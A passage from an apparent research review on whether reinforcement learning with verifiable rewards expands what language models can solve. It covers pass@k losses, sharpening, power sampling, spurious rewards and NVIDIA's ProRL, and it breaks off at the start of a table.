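Penalising wrong answers can also make a rare correct answer less likely. Suppose a simplified model chooses among three whole answers: wrong answer A with probability 0.70, wrong answer B with 0.29, and the correct answer with 0.01. With a softmax, penalising B raises the scores of the other two in proportion to their probabilities, so A gains most. One large step (η = 1) against B raises A to 0.90 and lowers the correct answer to 0.0065. The same step against A raises the correct answer to 0.011. The model samples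 A more often than B, so with small steps the correct answer gains slightly on average, but it can fall if the model happens to sample B unusually often.

The Qwen2.5-Math models give a clearer example of training on some problems making a model worse at others. These models answer some questions by writing code and others in ordinary language. Ordinary language was more accurate on the training problems, but code was more accurate on the Minerva benchmark. During training, the model gradually stopped using code on Minerva, and its pass@256 there dropped. It lost these problems because it switched to the method that worked better on the training problems, which could happen with problems of any difficulty.

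Nguyen and colleagues tested a remedy called SELF, which trains only on problems that the model gets wrong when it always picks the most probable next token. This excludes most of the easy problems. SELF also trains the model to keep reproducing the base model's own answers. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, in percent.

| Training | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 | Minerva, pass@1 | Minerva, pass@256 |
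|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 59.7 | 96.0 | 11.6 | 66.9 |
| GRPO | 80.4 | 92.8 | 29.4 | 60.7 |
| SELF | 79.8 | 97.8 | 30.4 | 71.7 |

SELF avoided the losses with almost no reduction in accuracy, but with the 1.5-billion-parameter model it scored below the base model on Minerva, at 68.8% against 70.7%. SELF both changes the choice of problems and pulls the model towards the base model's answers, so we can't tell from these scores which change had more effect. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) also reports that a replay method greatly reduced forgetting of the base model's correct reasoning.

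### Updates that can no longer widen the model's reach

The third explanation starts from the formula for pass@k. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, ask how much pass@k rises when a problem's pass rate p rises slightly. The answer is the derivative of 1 − (1 − p)^k:

$$k(1-p)^{k-1}$$

For k = 256, this gives:

| Pass rate p | pass@256 | Marginal value, 256(1 − p)^255 |
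|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 256 |
| 0.001 | 0.23 | 198 |
| 0.01 | 0.92 | 20 |
| 0.05 | 0.999998 | 0.0005 |
| 0.125 | practically 1 | 4 × 10⁻¹³ |

Raising a problem's pass rate by 0.001 adds about 0.2 to its pass@256 if the pass rate starts at 0.001, about 0.02 if it starts at 0.01, and practically nothing if it starts at 0.05. A problem solved in one of eight rollouts has an estimated pass rate of 0.125, well above 0.05. Yuan and colleagues conclude that training on such a problem can't extend the range of problems the model can solve, and call this overtraining. By this standard, nearly every GRPO update is overtraining, because GRPO learns only from groups with at least one success.

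The conclusion is a little too strong, because one success in eight doesn't mean the true pass rate is near 0.125. A problem with a pass rate of 0.002 produces a success in 1.6% of groups of eight, and its pass@256 is only 0.40. Wasted effort also doesn't by itself explain a loss, because an update that raises a problem's pass rate can't lower its pass@256. The loss has to come from side effects such as sharpening, which can also affect other problems.

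The timing is consistent with this, however. Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes (epochs) through the roughly 7,500 MATH training problems. Between epochs 5 and 20, average pass@1 on Minerva and OlympiadBench rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 dropped from 75.2% to 70.6%. Over the whole run, the share of groups with seven or eight correct answers grew from 16% to 64%. Zhou's run that stopped at step 300 also supports this, since it matched the full run's pass@1 and had a higher pass@256.

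### Training only on problems with no success

In their central experiment, Yuan and colleagues sampled eight rollouts per problem as usual but updated the model only on problems with a particular number of successes, with separate runs for zero, one, four and eight. Training only on problems with no successes raised pass@256 above the base model's on two difficult benchmarks. Training on problems with more successes lowered it, and the decline tended to grow with the number of successes.

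A difficulty band and dynamic sampling both remove the problems that helped here. Standard GRPO couldn't have learned from them either. Yuan and colleagues instead gave each wrong answer a reward of −1, without comparing it to the others in its group. When all eight answers in a group are wrong, the update makes all of them less probable. There is no correct answer to reinforce, so the update can help only by moving probability towards answers the model hasn't just tried.

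The result is hard to interpret because difficulty changes together with the kind of update. Every update penalises an answer when there are zero successes and reinforces one when there are eight. The decline could therefore come from reinforcing correct answers, regardless of difficulty. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* supports this explanation, since penalising wrong answers on problems of all difficulties also preserved pass@256. A run that only penalised the wrong answers in half-correct groups would help separate the two causes. Each result also comes from a single run.

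*Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) found that penalties alone only matched *DAPO*'s method at k = 32 on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and concluded that the larger benefit of penalties is limited to certain models.

Eight failures are also weak evidence that a problem is beyond the model. Many of the updates in this experiment probably came from problems the model could already solve occasionally, so the higher pass@256 doesn't necessarily mean it learned anything entirely new.

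### Problems gained and lost

Yuan and colleagues also tracked individual problems during an ordinary training run. The base model had 256 tries at each of 976 problems from AIME 2025, Minerva and OlympiadBench. It solved 711 and failed 265. After two epochs, the trained model solved 70 of the 265. By epoch 20 it solved only 38 of them, and it no longer solved 152 of the 711, a net loss of 114 problems.

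Some of these changes are noise. If a problem's pass rate hasn't changed, each success is equally likely to fall in the earlier or the later set of 256 answers. A single success falls in the later set half the time, so it is very weak evidence of a gain. Five successes all fall there only 3% of the time. At epoch 20, three of the 38 gained problems had at least five successes, whereas 32 of the 152 lost problems had at least five before training. If no pass rates had changed, gains and losses of this size would be about equally common, which means that many of the losses must be real. The three gains could be chance, since there were hundreds of problems.

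Yuan and colleagues also point out that 134 of the 265 problems were solvable at one or more of six checkpoints. Even with a constant pass rate of 0.001, though, a problem would be solved at least once in six such tests 78% of the time. The counts are good evidence that training loses problems, but they don't support the paper's confident claim that it also expands what the model can solve.

### What protecting hard problems costs

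Yuan and colleagues turned their analysis into a training method, Bayesian Boundary Gating. For each problem, it starts by treating all pass rates as equally likely, updates those probabilities with the number of successes in eight rollouts, and calculates the expected marginal value of training on the problem. With k = 16, the setting in their main experiments, groups with no success get 67% of the total weight, groups with one success get 23%, and groups with two or three share the rest. The method ignores groups with four or more. It also reduces the reward for a correct answer to 0.3 while keeping the full penalty for a wrong one.

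The table compares it with training that reduces the reward in the same way but without the weighting, and with two simple variants of that training. Each cell gives pass@1, then pass@256, in percent.

| Training | MATH500 | OlympiadBench | Minerva |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 64.5 / 96.2 | 28.5 / 78.5 | 24.4 / 80.9 |
| Reduced reward, 20 epochs | 76.5 / 94.4 | 38.5 / 73.7 | 38.9 / 77.9 |
| Same, stopped after 5 epochs | 74.0 / 96.6 | 36.3 / 77.4 | 36.0 / 79.4 |
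| Same, without groups of 6 or more successes | 73.6 / 96.0 | 37.9 / 77.2 | 35.0 / 80.8 |
| Bayesian Boundary Gating | 75.6 / 96.6 | 37.1 / 78.5 | 37.1 / 81.1 |

Boundary Gating's pass@1 was 0.9 to 1.8 points lower than that of the full 20-epoch run. It was also lower than GRPO's, by 1.9 points on MATH500 and 2.5 on OlympiadBench. Its pass@256 stayed at about the base model's level and was clearly higher only on AIME 2025, at 63.3% against 53.3%, a difference of three problems. The method mostly keeps the model from losing problems it could already solve, and there is little sign that it helps the model solve new ones.

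Leaving out the easiest groups also preserved most of the base model's pass@256. A difficulty band leaves out those groups too, but it also removes the hardest ones, to which Boundary Gating gives two thirds of the weight.

### Equal difficulty, opposite outcomes

Yang found that problems with the same pass rate before training can have very different pass rates after it, so difficulty alone doesn't decide which problems a model loses. The base model of ProRL-1.5B solved each of two AIME 2024 problems 14 times in 128 tries. After training, ProRL solved one of them 105 times in 128 tries and never solved the other. Chance can't explain the difference, because when Yang split the later answers into two sets of 64, the first problem had 53 successes in one set and 52 in the other.

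The pair is an extreme case of a general pattern. Yang compared ProRL's results on all 1,060 problems with the single curve that best predicts the new pass rate from the old one. If the old rate determined the new one, about 5% of problems would fall outside the range Yang allowed for chance, but 38% did. Single curves failed in all 20 of Yang's comparisons, which included other models, programming problems and supervised fine-tuning. Zhou's threshold is a curve of this kind, so it can't be the whole explanation. A training problem with a pass rate of 14 in 128 would also give at least one correct answer in 60% of groups of eight, so evidence would not be scarce.

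Training is more likely to lose problems that the base model rarely solved. Yang calls a problem locked if the base model solved it at least once and the trained model never did. Of the 27 competition problems that the base model solved exactly once in 128 tries, DeepScaleR locked 59% and ProRL 44%. Among the others, the median problem's pass rate rose about sevenfold. Fewer than 20% of the problems that the base model solved five to eight times were locked. Some of the locking among the hardest problems is due to chance, because a problem whose pass rate stays at 1 in 128 has a 37% chance of going unsolved in the next 128 tries.

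Locked problems made up 3.1% of the set for both DeepScaleR and ProRL. Removing them eliminates the crossover, but at 128 tries this is true by definition, because the locked problems are exactly the ones the trained model has lost. In a more informative control, Yang removed the same number of problems that had the same base success counts but weren't locked, and the crossover remained. The losses therefore come from a small group of problems and not from a general decline on hard problems, where performance improved on average.

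### A tempting wrong answer

Yang's explanation for the different outcomes is that two problems with the same pass rate can have very different distributions of wrong answers. If training squared the probability of each answer and rescaled the results to add up to 1, a correct answer with probability 0.1 would rise to 0.53 if 90 different wrong answers had probability 0.01 each. It would fall to 0.012 if a single wrong answer had the remaining 0.9. Real training is more complicated, but sharpening of this kind would raise the pass rate on the first problem and greatly reduce it on the second.

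The trained models' answers are consistent with this explanation. More than 99% of their answers to the locked problems ended normally with a final answer, so the token limit didn't cause the failures. On DeepScaleR's locked problems, the most common wrong answer typically made up 51% of all answers, compared with 32% on similarly hard problems that weren't locked. In about half the cases, it had already been the base model's most common wrong answer. Yang's controlled GRPO runs reduced the average number of different answers per problem from 18.2 to about four. Supervised fine-tuning, which did no worse than the base model at large k, reduced it to 8.6.

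To find out where the solutions went wrong, Yang gave ProRL the opening of a correct solution written by the base model and let it continue. The test covered nine locked problems, with 32 continuations for each opening. Openings of up to 128 tokens produced no correct answers. With 512 tokens, two of 288 continuations were correct, and with 2,048 tokens, six of 256. With 4,096 tokens, which was nearly the whole solution, 44 of 256 were correct. On one locked problem, about probability, the model found the overlap between regions that leads to the correct answer, 179/250, but then expressed doubt and returned to a simpler calculation. It gave the wrong answer 89/125 in 125 of 128 attempts.

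Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, found almost the reverse on the number game Countdown, where the trained model could still complete some kinds of solution but now rarely began them. They grouped solutions by their first number and operation. For groups that the model rarely started, supplying just that first step, such as "4 ×", raised the rate at which it completed a solution of the chosen kind from 1.8% to 21.2%.

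Zhou and Li studied neglected ways of solving a puzzle, which the model might still solve in another way, while Yang studied problems the model no longer solved at all. Countdown solutions are also short, with two or three operations, so little can go wrong after the first step. On longer mathematics problems, Zhou and Li found that later steps were a second source of failure. A hint about how to begin may therefore recover a neglected method on a short puzzle but fail on a long problem where the model keeps returning to the same wrong answer.

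## What does training change in the way a model solves a problem?

After training, a model can no longer solve some problems it could solve before, but this loss is small compared with the rise in its ordinary accuracy. Accuracy may rise because the model finishes more answers before the token limit, makes fewer mistakes on problems it could already solve, or solves problems it couldn't solve before. To find out which, researchers have divided the gain arithmetically, given the base model a few of the trained model's words, sharpened the base model's output distribution without training it, and trained models with rewards that don't use the correct answer.

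### Finishing, reliability and reach

Shan Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, starts from the fact that a model has to finish an answer to get it right. Let f be the share of a model's answers that end within the token limit, and a the share of those finished answers that are correct. Pass@1 is then f × a. With 0 for the base model and 1 for the trained one, the change in accuracy has two parts:

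$$f_1a_1-f_0a_0=\underbrace{(f_1-f_0)\,a_1}_{\text{finishing}}+\underbrace{f_0\,(a_1-a_0)}_{\text{reliability}}$$

Suppose the base model finishes 50% of its answers and gets 60% of those right, while the trained model finishes 90% and gets 65% of those right. Accuracy rises from 30% to 58.5%. Finishing more answers accounts for 26 points of the gain, and getting more of the finished answers right accounts for the other 2.5.

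Reach is the part of the gain that comes from problems the base model couldn't solve. Each model answers each of n problems eight times. Let U be the problems on which the base model finished all eight answers and got them all wrong, and U′ the problems on which the trained model did so. If p₁(q) and p₀(q) are the two models' accuracies on problem q, then

$$\text{reach}=\frac{1}{n}\left(\sum_{q\in U}p_1(q)-\sum_{q\in U'}p_0(q)\right)$$

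The subtraction corrects for chance, since either model can fail eight times on a problem it sometimes solves. Shan Yang calculates finishing and reliability on the problems outside U, then adds the subtracted term back to reliability so that the three parts sum to the total gain.

Reach is measured in accuracy, so a problem that the trained model solves once in eight tries counts as one eighth. Ten such problems in a set of 300 would add 0.4 points to reach. In a pass@k comparison with a large k, all ten could count in full and add 3.3 points. A small reach therefore doesn't rule out a larger gain in the number of problems a model can occasionally solve.

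### Twenty trained models and their bases

Shan Yang applied this split to 20 released models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The table shows results for five of them on 300 physics problems. Each model had roughly the same token limit as in its training. The last three columns are in percentage points.

| Model | Token limit | Answers finished, base → trained | Finishing | Reliability | Reach |
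|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL v2 | 8,000 | 45% → 99% | +20.3 | −2.6 | 0.0 |
| DeepScaleR | 24,000 | 94% → 98% | +2.0 | +2.7 | +0.4 |
| DeepMath | 24,000 | 94% → 99% | +2.5 | +5.2 | +0.7 |
| QuestA | 24,000 | 98% → 81% | −3.6 | +5.1 | +0.6 |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | 24,000 | 98% → 97% | −0.9 | +4.7 | +1.3 |

With limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, differences in how often models finished within the limit accounted for 82% of the change in score. Much of the trained models' advantage disappears when the base models get a higher limit. On problems where the trained models finished more often and scored higher at 4,000 tokens, they averaged 68% and their base models averaged 44%. With 64,000 tokens, the base models reached 80% on these problems.

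For 16 of the 20 models, the base already finished at least 93% of its physics answers at the training limit. Reliability rose in all 16, by 3.2 points on average. It also rose when Shan Yang counted only problems that the base and trained models both nearly always finished, so the gain isn't just due to which answers get finished. But some of the gain is presentation, since in 12 of 40 sampled cases where the trained model was right more often, the right and wrong answers differed only in their form or in how the checker graded them.

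Reach was at most 2.1 points on any of four test sets. Shan Yang also checked 144 cases in which a trained model solved a physics problem that its base model had answered wrong in all eight finished attempts. The models wrote more answers for 121 of these cases. The base solved 87 of the problems in 56 further tries, 22 more cases were not repeated when both models answered again, and nine differed only in the form of the answer, which left three. Yang read the other 23 cases without sampling more answers and found two more, so five of the 144 cases (3.5%) held up.

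Another check in the same paper gives more support to the idea that training adds new abilities. On 671 harder physics problems, the models got 24 more tries at problems that only one model in a pair (a base model and its trained version) had solved. In 162 cases the trained model succeeded again while the base model still failed, and in 70 cases the reverse happened. The difference is only about five problems per pair, or 0.7% of the set, but chance alone would be unlikely to produce it.

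The small figure for reach also depends on how the paper defines an unsolved problem. If the base model never gets a problem right but runs out of tokens on at least one of its eight tries, the paper counts any gain on that problem as finishing or reliability. Counting these problems as unsolved would raise ProRL v2's reach from 0.1 to 6.7 points. When given 64,000 tokens, the bases of three models with tight token limits solved 37 of the 84 such problems that the trained models got right. For 13 models with more generous limits, the bases solved only six of 72. A higher token limit therefore doesn't explain most of the gains in the second group, although the bases might still solve those problems very rarely.

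To see whether the trained models used new steps, Shan Yang had a language model compare right and wrong solutions to the same problems, then checked by hand the steps it flagged in 50 pairs. Yang judged ten of the steps found only in the trained model's solution to be new, but nine of those ten also appeared in other answers by the base model. This evidence is weak because it rests on one person's reading, and nine out of ten is compatible with a true share as low as 55%. A base model can also write every necessary step across separate answers without ever combining them in one solution.

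All the models in the audit wrote long reasoning before RLVR, and distillation had already expanded the range of problems they could solve. RLVR may add more to a model that comes straight from pretraining.

### Borrowing a few tokens from the trained model

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, studied such a model. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO and tested it on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, with 16 answers to each. Accuracy rose from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then let the two models write an answer together:

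1. Both models read the problem and the answer so far, and each scores every possible next token.
2. If the two models' most probable tokens differ, the trained model's choice goes into the answer.
3. If the most probable tokens are the same, the base model samples the next token as usual, at a temperature of 0.6.
4. Both models read the new token, and the process repeats until the answer ends or reaches 8,192 tokens.

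The trained model supplied only about 4% of the tokens, yet accuracy reached 18.4%, which is 90.5% of the gain from training.

This recovery is less surprising than it looks. If both models always took their most probable token instead of sampling, the procedure would reproduce the trained model's output exactly. The procedure also runs the trained model at every position, and at the other 96% its first choice matches the base model's. How rarely the two models' first choices differ is more informative than the recovery itself.

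A few changes can have a large effect, because the base model continues from text that includes every borrowed token. The joint answers averaged 6,217 tokens, about as long as the trained model's and nearly twice as long as the base model's, so the 4% that were borrowed came to about 250 tokens per answer. None of these was the base model's most likely token, so it would have picked each one less than half the time. Most of them probably didn't matter. In 38 correct answers to problems that the base model had failed 16 times, three quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording.

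One replacement did matter, in a problem that asks how many pairs of whole numbers between −100 and 100 satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The expression factors, giving two cases with 51 and 67 solutions. After one joint answer reached a total of 118, the base model's first choice was to start a new section, but the trained model's first choice, "Wait", replaced it. The base model then wrote most of a check for overlap, which showed that (0, 0) belonged to both cases and corrected the total to 117. The base model had not given that answer in any of 16 tries on its own.

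The table shows what happened when Zhang and colleagues borrowed less, or tried to imitate the trained model with fixed rules.

| How the answer is written | pass@1 (%) | pass@16 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0 | 30.0 |
| Base model, starting with "Alright" | 13.2 | 35.0 |
| Same, with the base model's own first choice wherever the models disagree | 14.7 | 36.7 |
| Trained model's first choice wherever the models disagree | 18.4 | 43.3 |
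| Trained model | 19.3 | 40.0 |
| Base model, with "Wait" forced in by a fixed rule | 4.5 | 20.8 |

The trained model nearly always begins with "Alright", and forcing the base model to begin with that word recovered 35% of the gain. This figure is rough, because the base model's own accuracy varied by about two points between runs, and starting with "Alright, I", which is closer to the trained model's usual opening, recovered only 17%. Part of the benefit may also come from avoiding a bad start. In 43% of the joint answers, "Alright" replaced "Assistant", which suggests that the base model was continuing the prompt's format instead of solving the problem.

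The later choices added another 5.2 points, but their value depends on where they occur. The trained model writes "Wait" about 5.7 times per answer and the base model 0.3 times, yet inserting the word by a fixed rule cut the base model's accuracy by more than half. Even a well-placed "Wait" doesn't always help. On a problem about rhombuses, a "Wait" taken from the trained model led the base model to question a false assumption about the diagonals, but it still kept the assumption.

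With 256 tries, the joint method solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model and 61.6% for the base model. Drawing 92% of whole answers from the trained model and the rest from the base model gave 61.5%. So it is possible to use the trained model's useful choices without its full loss of variety. The joint method's lead over the trained model is statistically reliable, but its lead over the base model is not quite, with a 95% interval from −0.3 to +10.7 points. The comparison also doesn't account for the extra computation the joint method needs to run two models for every token.

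### Sharpening the base model without training

If training only makes a base model's likely answers likelier, a better way of sampling should achieve the same effect. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tested this with power sampling. It raises the probability of every whole answer to a power α and rescales the results to add up to 1:

$$p_\alpha(y)=\frac{p(y)^\alpha}{\sum_{y'}p(y')^\alpha}$$

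With α = 4, the value they used, an answer that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable.

Lowering the temperature differs from power sampling because it sharpens the probabilities one token at a time. Suppose a model starts with "a" 40% of the time and then always continues the same way. It starts with "b" 60% of the time and then chooses equally between two continuations, so each answer starting with "b" has a probability of 30%. At the equivalent low temperature, the model starts with "b" 83% of the time, because "b" is the more likely first token. Power sampling starts with "a" 61% of the time, because "a" leads to the most likely complete answer.

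Nobody can add up the probabilities of all possible answers, so Karan and Du approximate the result by repeated rewriting:

1. The base model writes a block of 192 tokens.
2. The algorithm picks a random position in the text so far, and the base model rewrites everything after it.
3. If the new version is more probable under the sharpened distribution, after a correction for how easily the model proposes each version, the algorithm keeps it. If it is less probable, the algorithm keeps it only some of the time.
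4. After ten such attempts, the model adds another block.

On MATH500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 49.6% with plain sampling, 74.8% with power sampling and 78.5% after GRPO. Lowering the temperature alone raised the score to 69.0%, two thirds of the gain from GRPO. Power sampling also kept the base model's performance at large k. It needed about nine times as many tokens as plain sampling, but no training, answer key or verifier.

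Karan and Du also report that power sampling beat GRPO on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. The largest difference, for Phi-3.5-mini, is misleading because part of it comes from GRPO training on mathematics, which made the model worse at programming. The base model scored 21.3%, compared with 13.4% after GRPO and 73.2% with power sampling.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with newer models. On MATH-500, power sampling raised accuracy by 2.4 to 3.5 points across three base models, which is 18% to 27% of the gain from training. The improvement is smaller than in Karan and Du's test partly because Zhang and colleagues compared power sampling with sampling at a temperature of 0.6, which already sharpens the model's output distribution somewhat. On AIME, power sampling brought no consistent gain. On the 2024 problems, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 9.6% with power sampling and 10.0% with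 ordinary sampling, while the trained model scored 23.1%.

The difference between the benchmarks makes sense because sharpening can strengthen a likely wrong answer as easily as a right one. Qwen3-4B-Base gets 71% of MATH-500 right, so its likely answers there are usually correct, but on AIME it is wrong nine times out of ten.

The sampler itself also worked less well on longer answers. The share of AIME answers that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%, probably because repeated text is very predictable for a model. Zhang and colleagues divided answers of up to 8,192 tokens into 16 blocks, the same number Karan and Du had used for up to 3,072 tokens. Karan and Du warn that longer blocks need more rewrites, but Zhang and colleagues still allowed only ten per block. The AIME result is therefore clearer evidence against this sampler than against exact power sampling, which nobody can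 run.

### Rewards that ignore the right answer

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested training with the information removed from the reward. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps under several rewards. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training.

| What earns a reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The base model's most common answer | 27.1 |
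| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

These gains depended on the model family. Wrong-answer rewards also helped the general Qwen2.5 models, but misleading or random rewards almost never improved Llama and OLMo models, and sometimes made them worse. For OLMo2-7B, only correct rewards produced a significant gain.

A coin flip carries no information about an answer, so the changes caused by random rewards should cancel out on average. In a 2026 revision of the paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to GRPO's clipping rule, which favours what the model already tends to do. Suppose the rule stops training from moving a token's probability further once it has risen or fallen by 20%. A token with a probability of 0.9 can't rise by 20%, so the rule never limits its increases, but it does stop its decreases at 0.72. For a token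 with a probability of 0.01, the rule limits both. Tokens that are already likely therefore tend to become more likely. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) likewise concludes that clipped training with random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's output is.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code. Shao and colleagues found that 60.9% of these answers were right, compared with 28.0% of the others. Training with spurious rewards raised the share of answers with code to about 90% or more. If the model had used code in every answer, with the same success rate, its accuracy would have been 60.9%, a gain of 11.5 points. The coin-flip reward produced about twice that gain, so something else must have improved too.

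Memorisation is one possible explanation for gains from spurious rewards, such as those given at random or for wrong answers. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It completed 54.6% of the problems word for word, while Llama-3.1-8B completed 3.8%. On a benchmark released after the Qwen model, Qwen completed none. They then trained the Qwen model on newly generated arithmetic problems. Correct rewards improved it steadily, random rewards gave no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly made it worse. Shao and colleagues' results also fit this explanation. Random and wrong-answer rewards each added 10.2 points on AIME 2024, but spurious rewards added little on AIME 2025, which appeared after the model's training data ended.

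A low starting score could also explain the apparent gain from training. Wu, Zhang and colleagues found that the official chat format greatly reduced the base model's accuracy, and that much of the gain only restored the accuracy it had without that format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu object to several reinforcement learning papers on similar grounds, arguing that a trained model should at least beat its base model when the base model is given a few worked examples in the prompt.

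Neither memorisation nor anything unique to Qwen can fully explain why spurious rewards help. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that these rewards also helped a Llama model, but only on two kinds of logic puzzle. The effect seems to depend on whether a model already tends to work in a way that suits the task, so a gain on one model and one benchmark is weak evidence that a training method teaches anything.

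### What sharpening can and cannot explain

Sharpening can mean making a model's already likely answers more likely, or making its correct answers more likely. Only the first meaning fits power sampling and random rewards. That meaning explains why both can help where the base model's usual approach works, as on MATH-500. It doesn't explain why training with correct rewards helps on AIME or on new arithmetic problems, where the alternatives fail.

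Sharpening towards correct answers explains much more, including the trained model's preference for tokens that weren't the base model's first choice. Suppose that at some point in a solution the base model writes "So" 60% of the time, "Wait" 20% of the time and other words the remaining 20%. It goes on to answer correctly 40% of the time after "Wait" and 5% of the time after any other word. If training multiplies the probability of every correct solution by 101 relative to the wrong ones, "Wait" rises to 63% and "So" falls to 28%. The first choice has changed, although the base model could already produce every solution.

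This could explain most of the rise in reliability. *Reshaping Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports a matching pattern. After RLVR, models used the more successful ways of reasoning more often, while on several tasks the success rate of each way stayed about the same. One of the paper's comparisons is imperfect because the baseline for a SimpleRL-Zoo model is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, not the pretrained model that SimpleRL-Zoo started from.

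Even this kind of sharpening would raise the pass rate of every problem the base model can solve, so it doesn't predict that the trained model would fail some of them. It also doesn't explain the gains on unseen problems. The model was never rewarded for solving the AIME problems in Zhang and colleagues' test, so it must have learned something from other problems that carries over, such as when to stop and check a total. The few physics problems where the gains held up under repeated sampling are the best candidates for solutions outside the base model's practical reach, but the base models had at most 64 tries, too few to rule out an occasional success.

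## Does longer or larger training reach problems the base model never solved?

Many RLVR experiments train a model for only a few hundred steps, and only on mathematics, which the base model has already practiced a lot. If such runs rarely add new abilities, the reason may be that they are too short and too narrow. In 2025, NVIDIA researchers tested this by training a small model for thousands of steps on many kinds of task, a method they called prolonged reinforcement learning (ProRL). They reported that the trained model reliably solved puzzles that its base model never solved, however many answers they sampled.

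### A long run on varied tasks

ProRL started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters that had already been trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), NVIDIA's technical report on the model, describes eight successive runs that took about 16,000 GPU-hours in total. The runs used GRPO with dynamic sampling, mostly with 16 rollouts per problem and a limit of about 8,000 tokens. The table shows the training problems and the gain in average test score in each area.

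| Area | Training problems | Reward | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 40,000 | Right or wrong | 14.7 |
| Programming | 24,000 | Share of tests passed | 13.9 |
| Science | 25,000 | Right or wrong | 25.1 |
| Logic puzzles | 37,000 | Partial credit | 54.8 |
| Following instructions | 10,000 | Partial credit | 18.1 |

Such a long run is hard to keep stable. As the model moves away from its reference copy, the drift penalty can dominate the updates. The team therefore from time to time replaced the reference copy with a recent version of the model and reset the optimizer, which turns gradients into parameter changes. When they extended the first run without a reset, the model's score on programming contest problems fell sharply.

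The largest gain was on puzzles, where the base model had started lowest. NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL*, a later blog post, lists scores of 60.1 in mathematics, 51.4 in programming and 59.1 on puzzles after 2,000 steps. Subtracting the gains in the table gives base model scores of about 45, 38 and 4.

The puzzle score of 4 understates the base model's ability. The prompts asked for the answer between special tags, but the model usually put it in a box, as it had learned to do in mathematics, and so failed even simple algebra and arithmetic. Training easily corrected the formatting. On harder kinds of puzzle, such as games and abstract patterns, the trained model often made little progress despite a low starting score. *Scaling Up RL* attributes this to missing skills or background knowledge.

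### Which gains survive more sampling

NVIDIA's *Scaling LLM Reinforcement Learning with Prolonged Training Using ProRL v2* repeats the claim about unsolvable tasks for ProRL v2, which trained for 3,000 steps. It also reports that the trained model's answers share fewer phrases with pretraining data, and takes this as a sign of true innovation. But this doesn't show that the model found a new method, since its answers could use new wording for an old one.

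Wu and colleagues examined the puzzles more closely, accepting boxed answers, converting the base model's notation where necessary, and sampling up to 16,384 answers per puzzle. Four of the paper's eight authors had also worked on ProRL, so this wasn't an independent check, but most of the results count against ProRL's claim.

The first version of ProRL and the base model both solved every problem in nine kinds of puzzle when given enough tries. In a hard version of graph colouring, where neighbouring points must have different colours, ProRL solved 96% of problems with one try and the base model 12%, but both reached 100% with 2,048 tries. On three other kinds of puzzle, the base model overtook ProRL. In one that asks for the total number of legs in a list of animals, ProRL solved 28% with one try and the base model 4%, but with 1,024 tries the base model reached 40% and ProRL only 30%.

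ProRL kept its lead at every number of attempts tested on three more kinds of problem: finding the rule that transforms a row of digits, planning how to move boxes, and colouring graphs with 20 points. These results are the best evidence that ProRL expanded the set of problems the model could solve.

Across all 3,404 questions in the comparison, including mathematics, science and programming, losses were much more common than gains. The first version solved 36 questions that the base model never solved, but failed 163 that the base model did solve. ProRL v2, which trained for 1,000 more steps, had 48 gains and 175 losses, so both versions had a net loss of 127 questions. The two versions also differed in their token limits and other settings, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the extra steps. Of ProRL v2's 48 gains, 39 were outside mathematics.

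In independent tests, Yang found that ProRL did slightly but statistically reliably worse than the base model on competition mathematics at 128 tries per problem, and Shan Yang traced ProRL v2's gain in physics to finishing more answers within the token limit. Long training seems to have let the model solve a few kinds of puzzle that the base model couldn't, but in subjects the base model already handled well, it mostly made the model more reliable.

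Verma compared a base model with its trained version on 30 problems, giving each model 64 tries at each problem. The base model solved 20 and the trained model solved 19, but the trained model solved none of the ten that the base model had failed. Verma's team concluded that more training would only sharpen the model further, and cancelled a planned long run. Verma accepts that the result applies only to their own recipe, because they never tested ProRL's longer and more varied one.

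### More steps or more rollouts

*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) proposes that training first narrows the set of problems a model can solve, then can widen it again if training continues for long enough. Wu and colleagues saw no such recovery in a 300-step run that started from the same base model as ProRL. On OlympiadBench, the number of problems that only the trained model solved fell from 13 at step 30 to five at step 300, while the number that only the base model solved rose from 22 to 61. On AIME 2025 and Minerva, the trained model solved slightly more problems than the base model partway through training, but fewer by the end. The run was a tenth as long as ProRL v2's, so a later recovery remains possible.

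ProRL v2 had nearly stopped improving after 3,000 steps. In *BroRL*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) continued its training in two ways, one with the same 16 rollouts per problem and the other with 512 rollouts on fewer problems per step. The table shows average first-try scores; the last row comes from NVIDIA's post on BroRL.

| Further training | Hours | Mathematics | Programming | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
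| None | – | 61.7 | 52.0 | 61.3 |
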